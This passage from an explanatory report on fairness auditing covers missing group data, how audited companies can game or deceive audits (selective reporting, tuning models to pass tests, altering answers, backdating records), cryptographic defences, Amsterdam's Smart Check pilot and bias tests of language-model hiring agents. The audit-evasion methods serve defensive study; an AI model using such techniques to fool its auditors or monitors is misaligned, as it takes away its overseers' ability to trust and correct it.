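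Multicalibration also does not remove the conflict between calibration and equal selection or error rates. In US hiring, it faces a legal obstacle too, because the law that bars employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex also bars them from adjusting test scores on those grounds. An auditor could still use multicalibration's search to find where a score is wrong, and the vendor could respond by collecting better data or measuring something more relevant to the job.

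### Missing and inferred group membership

All these methods depend on group data that are often incomplete. Race was missing for 59.8% of the applicants whom Bommasani and colleagues studied, and sex for 52.0%. At Barcelona Activa, gender was missing from 24% of records. New York City's bias audits also lack some group data, and researchers have recalculated some of the audits to allow for this.

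Missing answers can bias a group's measured selection rate as well as reduce the sample. Suppose 100 people from group B report their group and the tool selects 50 of them, so the auditor calculates a rate of 50%. Another 100 people from B don't answer. The group's true rate could be anywhere from 25%, if the tool selected none of them, to 75%, if it selected them all. The auditor's figure is accurate only if the tool selected about half of the people who didn't answer.

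Wilson and colleagues considered this risk. Pymetrics told them that more than 75% of players answered its survey, a much higher share than in the later data. One possible reason is that employers decide whether pymetrics may ask the questions. An internal pymetrics study compared its survey with the records of four employers and found that people in every group were more willing to reveal their group to pymetrics than to the employers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study provides little evidence about people who told neither.

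Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the total adverse impact, because some applicants to the affected positions did not report their race and other positions had too few answers to test. The missing answers could also make the ratio for a particular position too high or too low, depending on who answered.

Some auditors estimate people's race when it isn't recorded. A common American method combines a person's surname with their neighbourhood, using census data. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in this person's neighbourhood. The odds that the person is Black are then 0.3 / 0.7 × 4 = 1.7, or a probability of 63%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood.

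If the auditor classifies this person as Black, the guess has a 37% chance of being wrong. Random mistakes of this kind make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, the tool selects 50% of A and 30% of B, and the auditor misclassifies 20% of each group. The selection rate will be 46% for people classified as A and 34% for those classified as B, so the impact ratio will appear to be 0.74 instead of 0.60.

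Other mistakes can exaggerate a gap. If Black applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods are selected less often than other Black applicants, a method that infers race from neighbourhood will identify mainly those with the lower selection rate. The auditor would then overestimate the disadvantage of Black applicants in general.

An auditor who knows how often the guesses are wrong can sometimes correct for the errors. In the example with 20% errors, the auditor can recover the true rates of 50% and 30% from the observed rates of 46% and 34%, as long as the tool selects misclassified people at the same rate as the rest of their true group. To find the error rate, the auditor needs some applicants who have reported their group and are typical of those who haven't. Bommasani and colleagues could not have inferred race from surnames because the pymetrics data did not include applicants' names.

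## Can the audited party shape the result?

A company under audit usually knows its system better than the auditor does, and it often controls the data and records the auditor sees. It can report only the figures that suit it, build a model to do well on a particular test, or deceive the auditor. Even an auditor with no financial tie to the company has to guard against all of these.

### Choosing which figure to report

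Suppose the screening tool's vendor has a year of decisions about 1,000 applicants from each of groups A and B, and counts any ratio of at least 0.8 as a pass.

| What the vendor reports | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected, whole year | 50% | 38% | 0.76 | Fail |
| Share selected, January to June only | 50% | 43% | 0.86 | Pass |
| Share scoring above 50, although the employer's threshold is 60 | 65% | 54% | 0.83 | Pass |
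| Share selected, comparing B with all applicants instead of A | 44% (all) | 38% | 0.86 | Pass |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | Pass |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 63% | 0.79 | Fail |

Every figure is correct, so a vendor could publish any of the four passes without lying. It could also pool several jobs, as pymetrics did, or report on an older version of the model.

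A vendor that can choose which quarter to report can also take advantage of chance. Suppose a tool's long-run selection rates are 50% for one group and 38% for another, a ratio of 0.76. If 100 people from each group apply every quarter, the ratio will still reach the passing mark of 0.8 by luck in about 38% of quarters. A vendor that can pick its best quarter will therefore have a passing figure in about 85% of years.

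In research, p-hacking means trying different variables or tests until one gives a statistically significant result, then publishing only that one. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two equivalents in fairness testing. A company can keep to one metric but change which characteristics, such as age, it tests, or it can calculate many metrics and report only one that it passes.

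Unlike most researchers, a company usually wants a result that is not significant, so a standard remedy for p-hacking can backfire. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests to prevent false alarms. If a gap between two groups had a 2% probability of arising by chance, it would be significant at the 5% level in a single test. If the company also tested nine irrelevant characteristics, the corrected level would be 0.5% and the same gap would no longer be significant. The auditor should therefore decide which groups to test.

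In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) show how choosing a model from a single test can mislead. They trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to narrow the gap in selection rates between men and women. They did this ten times, each time splitting the data at random into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20 percentage points, about twice that of each of the other three. But in one of the ten splits its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who looked only at that split, by mistake or on purpose, would have chosen the model with the largest average gap.

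The three researchers call this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking. They point out that US law requires people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not just due to chance or to one way of measuring it. They argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face the same scrutiny.

### Fixing the choices in advance

The main defence is to settle the test before anyone sees the results. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their planned fairness tests and document every analysis they run. If the screening vendor had registered "share selected, whole year, B compared with A", it could not later have switched to using only January to June without the auditor noticing.

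The plan should also say when the audit ends, because otherwise somebody could stop it at a favourable moment. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose a design in which the auditor fixes the metric, the tolerance, the maximum number of queries and the stopping rule beforehand. The auditor then draws people from a pool in random order and updates this figure after each answer:

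Λ = log (likelihood of the data if the gap exceeds the tolerance / likelihood if it doesn't)

Each likelihood uses the selection rates that best fit the data under that assumption. The auditor reports a violation if the likelihood ratio Λ rises above an upper limit and compliance if it falls below a lower one. If the queries run out first, the result is inconclusive. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and selection rates of 50% and 38%, the data would be about 1.6 times as likely under a violation as under compliance after 100 people from each group, and about 150 times as likely after 1,000 from each.

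In the experiments, models with gaps close to the tolerance often produced inconclusive results. Tests of equal opportunity were also harder to complete because they count only qualified people, which leaves a smaller pool. The researchers chose the limits for practical reasons and do not claim that these limits guarantee exact error rates.

Registration doesn't help if the vendor registers a convenient choice. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes a multiverse analysis, which sets out the decisions behind a model and its evaluation and shows how different combinations change the result. Publishing all six rows of the table above would be a small version of this. Readers could then ask why the vendor preferred one row, but counting the passes would prove little because a vendor can always add easy tests.

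### Building a model to pass the test

A vendor that knows the test in advance can also design its system to pass. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) criticises popular fairness software for building in the four-fifths rule without its legal context. A developer using such software may treat a ratio of 0.8 as the goal.

A model can reach the goal for New York City's scoring rate without helping many applicants, because the rate counts everyone who scores above the median, while an employer may interview only the highest scorers. For example, if 1,000 people apply from each group, the employer might interview only the top 200.

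| | Above the median: A, B | Ratio | Interviewed: A, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 600, 400 | 0.67 | 140, 60 | 0.43 |
| Model retrained to pass | 540, 460 | 0.85 | 140, 60 | 0.43 |

The retrained model moves 60 more people from group B above the median, but none of them gets an interview. A vendor can also shift the harm to people the test doesn't cover. It might improve its ratio for race by replacing applicants' postcodes with the year they left school, which would put older applicants at a disadvantage.

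A focus on one test may partly explain why pymetrics models that passed before release later showed adverse impact in some positions.

An auditor can make it harder for a vendor to build a model just to pass the audit by measuring selection at the employer's real threshold and counting final decisions as well as scores. It also helps to announce the main criterion but keep some other checks private, because a vendor can't tune its model to a check it doesn't know about. Even so, Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no list of checks can cover everything.

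### Deceiving the auditor

A company can also give the auditor unrepresentative data, or answers from a system that differs from the one in use. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The platform would have looked cleaner to the regulators than it was for its users.

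An auditor can be misled even when there is no proof that the audited party intended it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites inconsistent data that Meta gave academics, and a study of political polarisation during which Facebook's algorithm behaved differently from before.

Hiding a small disparity takes very few false answers. If a company knows which people are in the auditor's sample, the minimum number of answers it must change is:

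(gap − tolerance) × number of people in the smaller group

Godinot and colleagues calculate that if each group has 200 people and the gap is 1 percentage point above the tolerance, changing two answers is enough to bring the gap down to the tolerance.

Testing more people doesn't fully solve the problem if the company can change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that keeps its answers for the people in the audit but may change every other decision. They prove that it can always widen the gap in selection rates by at least:

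(N − B) / s

Here N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor can test, and s is the size of the larger group. In the two-group example, N is 880, the sum of the 500 people rejected from group A and the 380 selected from group B. Even if the auditor chose the best 400 people to test, the company could widen the gap by (880 − 400) / 1,000, or 48 points, from 12 to 60.

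This is a worst case, since the company would have to reject every untested applicant from B and select every untested applicant from A. In experiments with ordinary models, the gap grew less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the growth but did not eliminate it.

### Committing to a model before the test

The auditor can learn much more from a sample if the company can't change its model afterwards. The company can publish a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the model that reveals nothing about it but will no longer match if anyone alters the model. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model gave a certain result on a test, without revealing how the model works.

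Such a proof can be valid but misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that sees the test data before committing to a model can prepare one that behaves well only on those data. In one experiment, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but scored about 30% on new cases from the same population. Other models had almost no gap in selection rates during the audit and nearly the largest possible gap afterwards. The paper also reviews nine published certification schemes and finds that six were at least partly vulnerable, several of them because they allowed public test data.

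Their remedy depends on the order of events. The company commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh data, and only after that does the company prove the result. Suppose the company promises an error rate of at most 10%, and the auditor passes the model if it gets no more than 12% of n fresh cases wrong. A model that keeps the promise will fail, and a model with a true error rate above 14% will pass, each with a probability of at most:

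2e^(−2nδ²)

where δ is the margin of 2 percentage points, written as 0.02. With 10,000 cases, this is less than 0.1%. The auditor can halve the margin by using 40,000 cases. Luck and colleagues prove a similar result for demographic parity.

This doesn't contradict Verma and colleagues, who consider a company that may change its model after the test. But the guarantee holds only if the auditor draws the cases independently from the population the system will serve. The auditor also needs new cases for each audit, because a company that has learned the old ones could prepare for them.

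*FairZK* (2025) describes a system that calculates fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without a test dataset. The system produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. An auditor would still have to check that the summary describes the real applicants.

### Linking the tested model to real decisions

A commitment identifies the model the auditor tested, but the company might use another one for real decisions. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proposes a log that can expose this. For each decision, the applicant's software signs the application and the company signs its answer, so neither can later deny what it sent. The applicant's software also sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the exchange. The company must later prove that its logged decisions meet the fairness limit and that a random sample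 of them came from the certified model.

The auditor can check a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. If 1% of the company's answers differed from the certified model's, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the log held ten thousand decisions or ten million. For models with tens of millions of parameters, Franzese and colleagues report an average of less than ten seconds of computing per logged decision. They assume that applicants give true information and that no two of the three parties collude.

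Few employers could ask applicants to install such software. The company could instead keep a simpler log of each application, its score and the fingerprint of the model that produced it. The auditor could then run a random sample of the applications through the certified model and compare the scores. This evidence would be weaker, because the company could alter a log that only it holds.

### Checking answers against private knowledge

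Sometimes an auditor can only send questions to the tool and read its answers. The auditor can compare those answers with independent evidence, such as a set of applications that outside experts have already assessed. If many of the answers are surprising given the experts' assessments, the company may have altered them to look fair.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor expects, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. If the evidence is private, the chance of catching a company that makes the fewest changes needed to look fair depends on how far an honest model's answers may plausibly differ from the experts' assessments, and how far those assessments are from equal selection rates. Detection is certain when these two distances are equal, and impossible when the assessments already have equal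 rates.

The calculation assumes that every honest model falls within the plausible range and that all models in that range are equally likely. Real models were harder to audit. The researchers ran tests on US employment records and celebrity photographs, giving the auditor up to 5,000 cases. The disparity a company could hide fell to zero only for an easy task, recognising whether someone was smiling. In the harder tasks, honest models also made mistakes, which let a dishonest company hide some changes.

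Godinot and colleagues suggest hiding the sample as well. The company must answer questions about a large set of people, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor look up some of the answers without revealing which. The auditor also includes k check questions to which it already knows the system's real answers. The probability of catching a false answer is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where m of the n answers are false and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check question. In an example with COMPAS data, a company wanted to hide half of a racial gap. With 50 check questions, the calculated chance of catching it rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90% with a hidden sample. On a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up 8% of cases, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

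These gains depend on how confident the company wants to be. To be at least 80% sure of passing an audit it can't see, it has to change more answers than strictly necessary. If it accepted roughly even odds of passing, it could change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the check questions would be no more likely to expose it.

### False or empty records

A process-based audit faces similar problems. A company can write a risk assessment after release and backdate it, or record a review that nobody carried out. It can also have a genuine policy that its staff ignore.

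When the company finishes a document, it can send the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of it that day. The auditor can later use the fingerprint to confirm that the document existed then and hasn't changed. The fingerprint doesn't show that the contents are true or that anyone acted on them, so the auditor still has to compare the records with what happened.

| Record | Cross-check | Sign of a false or empty record |
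|---|---|---|
| Test report for version 4 | Repeat the test on the stored version and data | The result differs, or nobody can find the version |
| Decision to set the threshold at 60 | Compare the scores of selected and rejected applicants | Applicants with scores of 55 got through |
| Policy that recruiters review every recommendation | Look at how often and how quickly they overrule the tool | Recruiters accepted all 2,000 recommendations within seconds |
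| Rule to investigate any month with an impact ratio below 0.8 | Recalculate the monthly ratios from the decisions | Four months fell below 0.8, but the file contains one investigation |
| Complaints procedure | Follow real complaints from receipt to outcome | Staff closed every complaint without reopening a decision |

The auditor should ask about these signs before drawing a conclusion. Recruiters might accept every recommendation because they agree with them all, though they could hardly have read each application in a few seconds. The monthly comparison is more conclusive because the company's own rule required four investigations.

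Outsiders can sometimes make such a comparison too, as the doubts about pymetrics' retesting of its models show.

When records are missing, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis of a statistical test with a legal presumption, which stands until somebody produces enough evidence to overturn it. An auditor could presume that no review took place unless a log shows one. The EEOC guidelines already take a similar approach to employers who keep no data on adverse impact.

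Cross-checks fail if the company has falsified both sides of the comparison in the same way. At least one side should come from outside the company, such as from applicants who kept their decision letters or a vendor with its own list of software updates. If an applicant's rejection letter is dated before the recorded review of the application, the company must explain how a recruiter could have reviewed the decision before the letter was sent.

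## Do fairness results from before release hold in use?

A fairness test run in good faith before release can still be wrong about the system in use. Developers usually test a model on past cases that people decided without it. After release, different people apply, staff react to the model's advice, and its decisions affect which records exist for the next test. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an unusually well-documented example, because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on city data.

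### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

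The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a model whose predictions are relatively easy to trace to its inputs. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it recommended investigating any application that scored above 0.56.

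The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Although the team removed age and some other variables in response to the council's criticism, the council called for the project to end in March 2022. It argued that analysing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

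The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people and that all groups should bear this burden equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
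|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the city's metric and on two of the others, while Dutch applicants did worse on the remaining one. The same conflict arose over COMPAS.

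### From reweighting to the pilot

The team also ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors for comparison, which agencies rarely do.

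The team reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that did not. This weakened the association in the training data between a non-Western background and errors. In tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

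Sometime between spring and late summer 2023 (sources differ on the dates), the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision. The table shows which group had the higher false positive share at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model, in tests | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
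|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The journalists found that it wrongly flagged parents more often than non-parents, a comparison the city had not made. Reweighting had widened that gap. In late November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €535,000.

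The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. It publishes no figures to support this, whereas Lighthouse Reports used counts from the city itself. But the city supplied only totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

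"Inconclusive" may still be a fair description of the gap between women and men. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The relative gap is about 22%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the relative gap would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation.

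### Failure or safeguard?

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the project shows that careful process cannot fix a bad idea. The city had tested for bias, assessed the effect on human rights and trained staff not to trust the model too much, but the model was unfair. De Zwart had warned that reweighting by nationality might disadvantage other groups, such as migrant women. The Participation Council had objected to the project more than a year before the pilot.

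On the other reading, the process worked, because the city tested the model in a limited trial, measured the results and stopped before the model could affect many more people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model but accepted that the city could not rule out that it discriminated.

Both readings are partly right. The tests before the pilot caught the bias in the first model but wrongly suggested that the second was ready. The city learned this only because it had planned to measure errors in real use. Unfairness continued after the city stopped the model, because applications went back to caseworkers, whose errors, by the city's own analysis, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, asked whether the money would have done more good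 if the city had hired people to talk to residents.

### Why results change after release

The most obvious problem was distribution shift, which means that the people a model meets in use differ from those in its data. More than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data deserved investigation. In practice, caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If the deserving and undeserving cases otherwise resemble those in the training data, an applicant's real odds are:

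real odds = odds according to the score × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. If the base rate was 50% in training and is 7% in use, the real odds are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.10, a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a real probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations.

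A shift like this can also create a gap between groups. The figures for the first model imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in that dataset deserved investigation. Suppose a corrected model wrongly flags 15% of all applicants in each group and so passes the city's test. Its false positive rate is then 15 / 40 = 38% for non-Dutch applicants and 15 / 53 = 28% for Dutch ones. If only 7% of each group deserves investigation in real use and the false positive rates stay the same, the model will wrongly flag 35% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch ones.

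In the pilot, however, the gap went the other way, so a lower base rate doesn't easily explain the reversal. Nobody has established the cause, but reweighting may have overcorrected for a bias that was weaker among new applicants than among the people the city had investigated before.

Populations also keep changing after release. The research survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that economic trends and people's decisions about whether to apply can change the pool of loan applicants.

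Fairness results can also differ after release because the test samples were small. If a model wrongly flags 60 of 400 people in each of two groups during testing, the true rate for one group could still be a third higher than for the other. A later test could reveal that gap even if nothing had changed.

People may also behave differently when their decisions have consequences. The experts who checked Smart Check's first results knew that no applicant would suffer from a mistake, while the pilot's investigators were handling live cases. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. If investigators wanted stronger evidence before confirming a flag on a Dutch applicant, more flags on Dutch applicants would count as false positives, even though the model had not changed. There is no evidence that this happened in Amsterdam, but a test on old records could not have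 ruled it out.

Finally, decisions shape later data. Ensign and others showed how this can happen in policing, where officers record more crime in the neighbourhoods they watch more closely, which seems to justify sending more officers there. The same could happen at a welfare agency. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 claims, 10% of which contain an error, and the agency investigates 200 claims from group A and 50 from group B. It will find about 20 errors in A and 5 in B. If the developer treats all the remaining claims as correct, the next model will be trained on data in which A seems four times as risky as B.

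### How equal selection can leave a group worse off

A decision can also change the people it affects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a simple model of lending. A borrower who repays gains credit score, and one who defaults loses it. The change in a group's average score is:

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

For each score x, π(x) is the share of the group with that score, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in a borrower's score. The sum covers all scores. People who don't get a loan keep their score.

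Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. The bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so without a fairness rule it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Group A has 900 people and group B has 100.

| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Average score change per borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
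| 90% | 60% | 10% | +35 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | +5 |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | −25 |

The bank lends to 60% of A and 10% of B, and B's average score rises by 3.5 points. Now suppose it must lend to both groups at the same rate. Most of its profit comes from A, so it keeps lending to 60% of A and raises B's rate to match. Sixty people in B get loans, 40 of whom have only an even chance of repaying. B's average score falls by 6 points:

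(10 × 35 + 10 × 5 − 40 × 25) / 100 = −6

An auditor who looked only at selection rates would find them equal. Equal opportunity would be slightly worse in this example, because the bank would have to lend to about 65 people in B.

Liu and colleagues proved that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average score. Each can avoid harm that the other would cause. The effect also depends on the groups' relative size. If A and B were equally large, the bank would meet the parity rule by cutting its loans to 20% of A or less, because lending to a high share of B would lose it too much money.

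The example doesn't show that banks should ignore fairness. If the bank underestimates how often people in group B repay, it lends them too little, and a rule that raises their selection rate is more likely to help. The model follows only one round of lending and ignores the lasting harm a refusal may do. A bank with no fairness rule never lowers a group's average score in this model, but only because the researchers assumed that the bank's loss from a default is larger, relative to its gain from a repayment, than the borrower's.

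The researchers suggest choosing which loans to make based on their effect on the disadvantaged group, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to the 20 people in B with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and the group's average would rise by 4 points. This requires predicting accurately how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that limits the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects, but the method also needs enough data about those effects.

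### Short prompts and realistic tasks

Language models add another difficulty because rewording a task can change how a model behaves. Many bias tests ask short questions and grade the text of the answer, for example by checking whether the model prefers a stereotype. An employer's prompt may instead include a whole CV, a job description and instructions about how many people to select.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured how such details affect bias. In a simple hiring prompt with an instruction to avoid bias, four open-source models showed less than 2% bias. When they added a company's name, location and culture description from public careers pages, the same instruction no longer prevented substantial bias. With Meta's details in the prompt, three leading commercial models showed racial bias of 6% to 9% in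 yes-or-no decisions. The bias disappeared when the models also had to give their reasoning, but returned when they were told to be highly selective. An employer that tested only one of these prompts could easily have misjudged how biased a model would be with another.

Fairness results also depend on the form of the decision. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs that still contained subtle social and cultural clues, such as the languages a person speaks. Results were further from the ideal when models scored candidates and shortlisted the best than when they compared candidates directly. Several models had small gaps between groups but were far from the ideal, perhaps because a tiny change in score can decide who gets the top mark and a place on the shortlist. Asking for a rationale increased bias on average, but it reduced bias in some models, and the overall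 pattern was not statistically significant.

These two tests produced conflicting results on whether asking a model to explain itself helps, so an employer can't rely on it as a general remedy. Results from other studies differ on which groups are at a disadvantage. An and others found gaps that varied in direction across roughly 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. When Haim and others asked models for advice using 42 prompt templates, the advice was least favourable for names associated with Black women.

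Some researchers start from real people's profiles. Anzenberg (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared general-purpose models with a hiring model from Eightfold, using candidates' declared race and gender. The lowest impact ratio by race was 0.957 for Eightfold's model and at most 0.809 for the general-purpose ones. For combinations of race and gender, the figures were 0.906 and 0.773. Anzenberg works for Eightfold, so an independent test would be more convincing. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built artificial profiles from real ones on Malt, the freelance marketplace where they work. They tested every combination of the characteristics they varied, which let them measure how much weight a model gives to each characteristic and whether that weight depends on a person's group, neither of which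 can be worked out from a selection rate.

### AgentFairBench

Companies increasingly use language models as agents that take actions as well as answer questions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models made different decisions about the same person under different names. Three were Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and one was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with public weights. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions on invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile appeared under six types of name (male or female, and white, Black or Hispanic). Four prompts asked the models to decide directly, reason first, imagine a panel discussion, or say whether they wanted more information. The researchers used a fifth to check whether length alone made a difference.

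The researchers first corrected a mistake in their own method. A model may score the same application differently each time, so they had compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six names with the usual difference between two repeated answers. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than any two of them. If the noise is normally distributed, the gap across six names will be about 2.25 times the difference between two repeats even if names have no effect. In an earlier draft, they had found a ratio of about 2.4 and mistaken it for substantial bias. In the new data, 32 of 40 results were above the noise level under the faulty comparison but only 10 were under the corrected one, and most of those 10 were unreliable because the model barely varied its answers.

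They then tested whether the same groups tended to score lower across profiles. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a pattern in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. All four were in hiring, and names associated with white men scored lowest in each, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 24 of 48 applications from white men (50.0%) and 31 of 48 from Black women (64.6%), an impact ratio of 0.77. The ratio is imprecise because it rests on so few decisions. Black men scored lowest in the comparison with the study's largest gap, 4.54 points, but that gap was not statistically significant.

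Morla and colleagues are cautious about what this means. Names suggest social class as well as race, and with five names per group, one unusual name could skew the results. Three of the models came from one company. The "agents" each answered a single prompt and never used a tool, so the test can't show whether bias builds up over a longer task. This could happen, since Madigan and others found bias in a simulation of credit scoring by several agents that they could not trace to any single agent. Morla and colleagues call their benchmark a screen to use before release and warn against treating a pass as clearance to deploy.

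### What a test before release can rule out

A failed test is often enough to stop a release. The first version of Smart Check was biased on recent applications, so the city did not need a live trial to know that it should not use that version. If a tool rejects a CV under one name and repeatedly accepts it under another, the employer has found a fault that does not depend on who applies next year.

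A pass rules out only effects that the test could have detected. With 24 profiles and two answers for each name, AgentFairBench had a 98% chance of detecting a group whose scores were lower by 0.8 standard deviations of the model's ordinary variation, and a 66% chance if they were lower by 0.5. A null result is therefore much weaker evidence against a moderate effect than against a large one. None of the four hiring effects was significant when the researchers used only the first 12 profiles. They recommend 36 profiles with three answers each, which would raise the chance of detecting a 0.5 shift to about 97%.

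An employer can often run a larger test than this. If it submits 1,000 randomly chosen CVs under two names each and the decision never changes, it can be 95% confident that swapping those names would change fewer than about 0.3% of decisions. The result holds for that model version, prompt and threshold, and for similar applicants. The test would not show whether the tool disadvantages people through their work history or education, which stay the same when the name changes.

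Developers can also check in advance how a result depends on the population. Amsterdam could have recalculated its error rates for a base rate of 7% before the pilot, and might have noticed that the threshold was too low. For a language model, the employer should test the exact prompt it plans to use, including the company description and the number of people to shortlist. But only a limited trial with real staff can show how investigators or recruiters will respond to the tool's advice, and even a limited trial exposes the people being assessed to the tool's mistakes.

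## Can monitoring detect unfairness after release?

A trial like Amsterdam's lasts a few months, and the applicants, the staff and the model can all change afterwards. Monitoring repeats the measurement for as long as the system is in use, with rules agreed beforehand for when to act. How soon it can detect a new gap between groups depends on how many people the system assesses, how long it takes to learn the true outcomes, and how many false alarms the organisation will tolerate.

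### What a monitoring plan specifies

An organisation should write its plan before the first results arrive, or whoever reads them can explain away a bad month. The table compares a possible plan for the screening tool with the one Meta followed for housing advertisements under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Guidehouse checked Meta's results for May to August 2024 in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

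| | Screening tool | Meta's housing advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Selection rates; later, true positive rates | Difference between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it |
| Groups | A and B | Sex; race, estimated from surname and area |
| Window | One month | Four months |
| Tolerance | A gap of 5 percentage points | A difference of 10%, and a stricter limit of 5% |
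| Alarm rule | Monthly excesses over the tolerance add up to more than 10 points | Too few advertisements stay within the tolerance |
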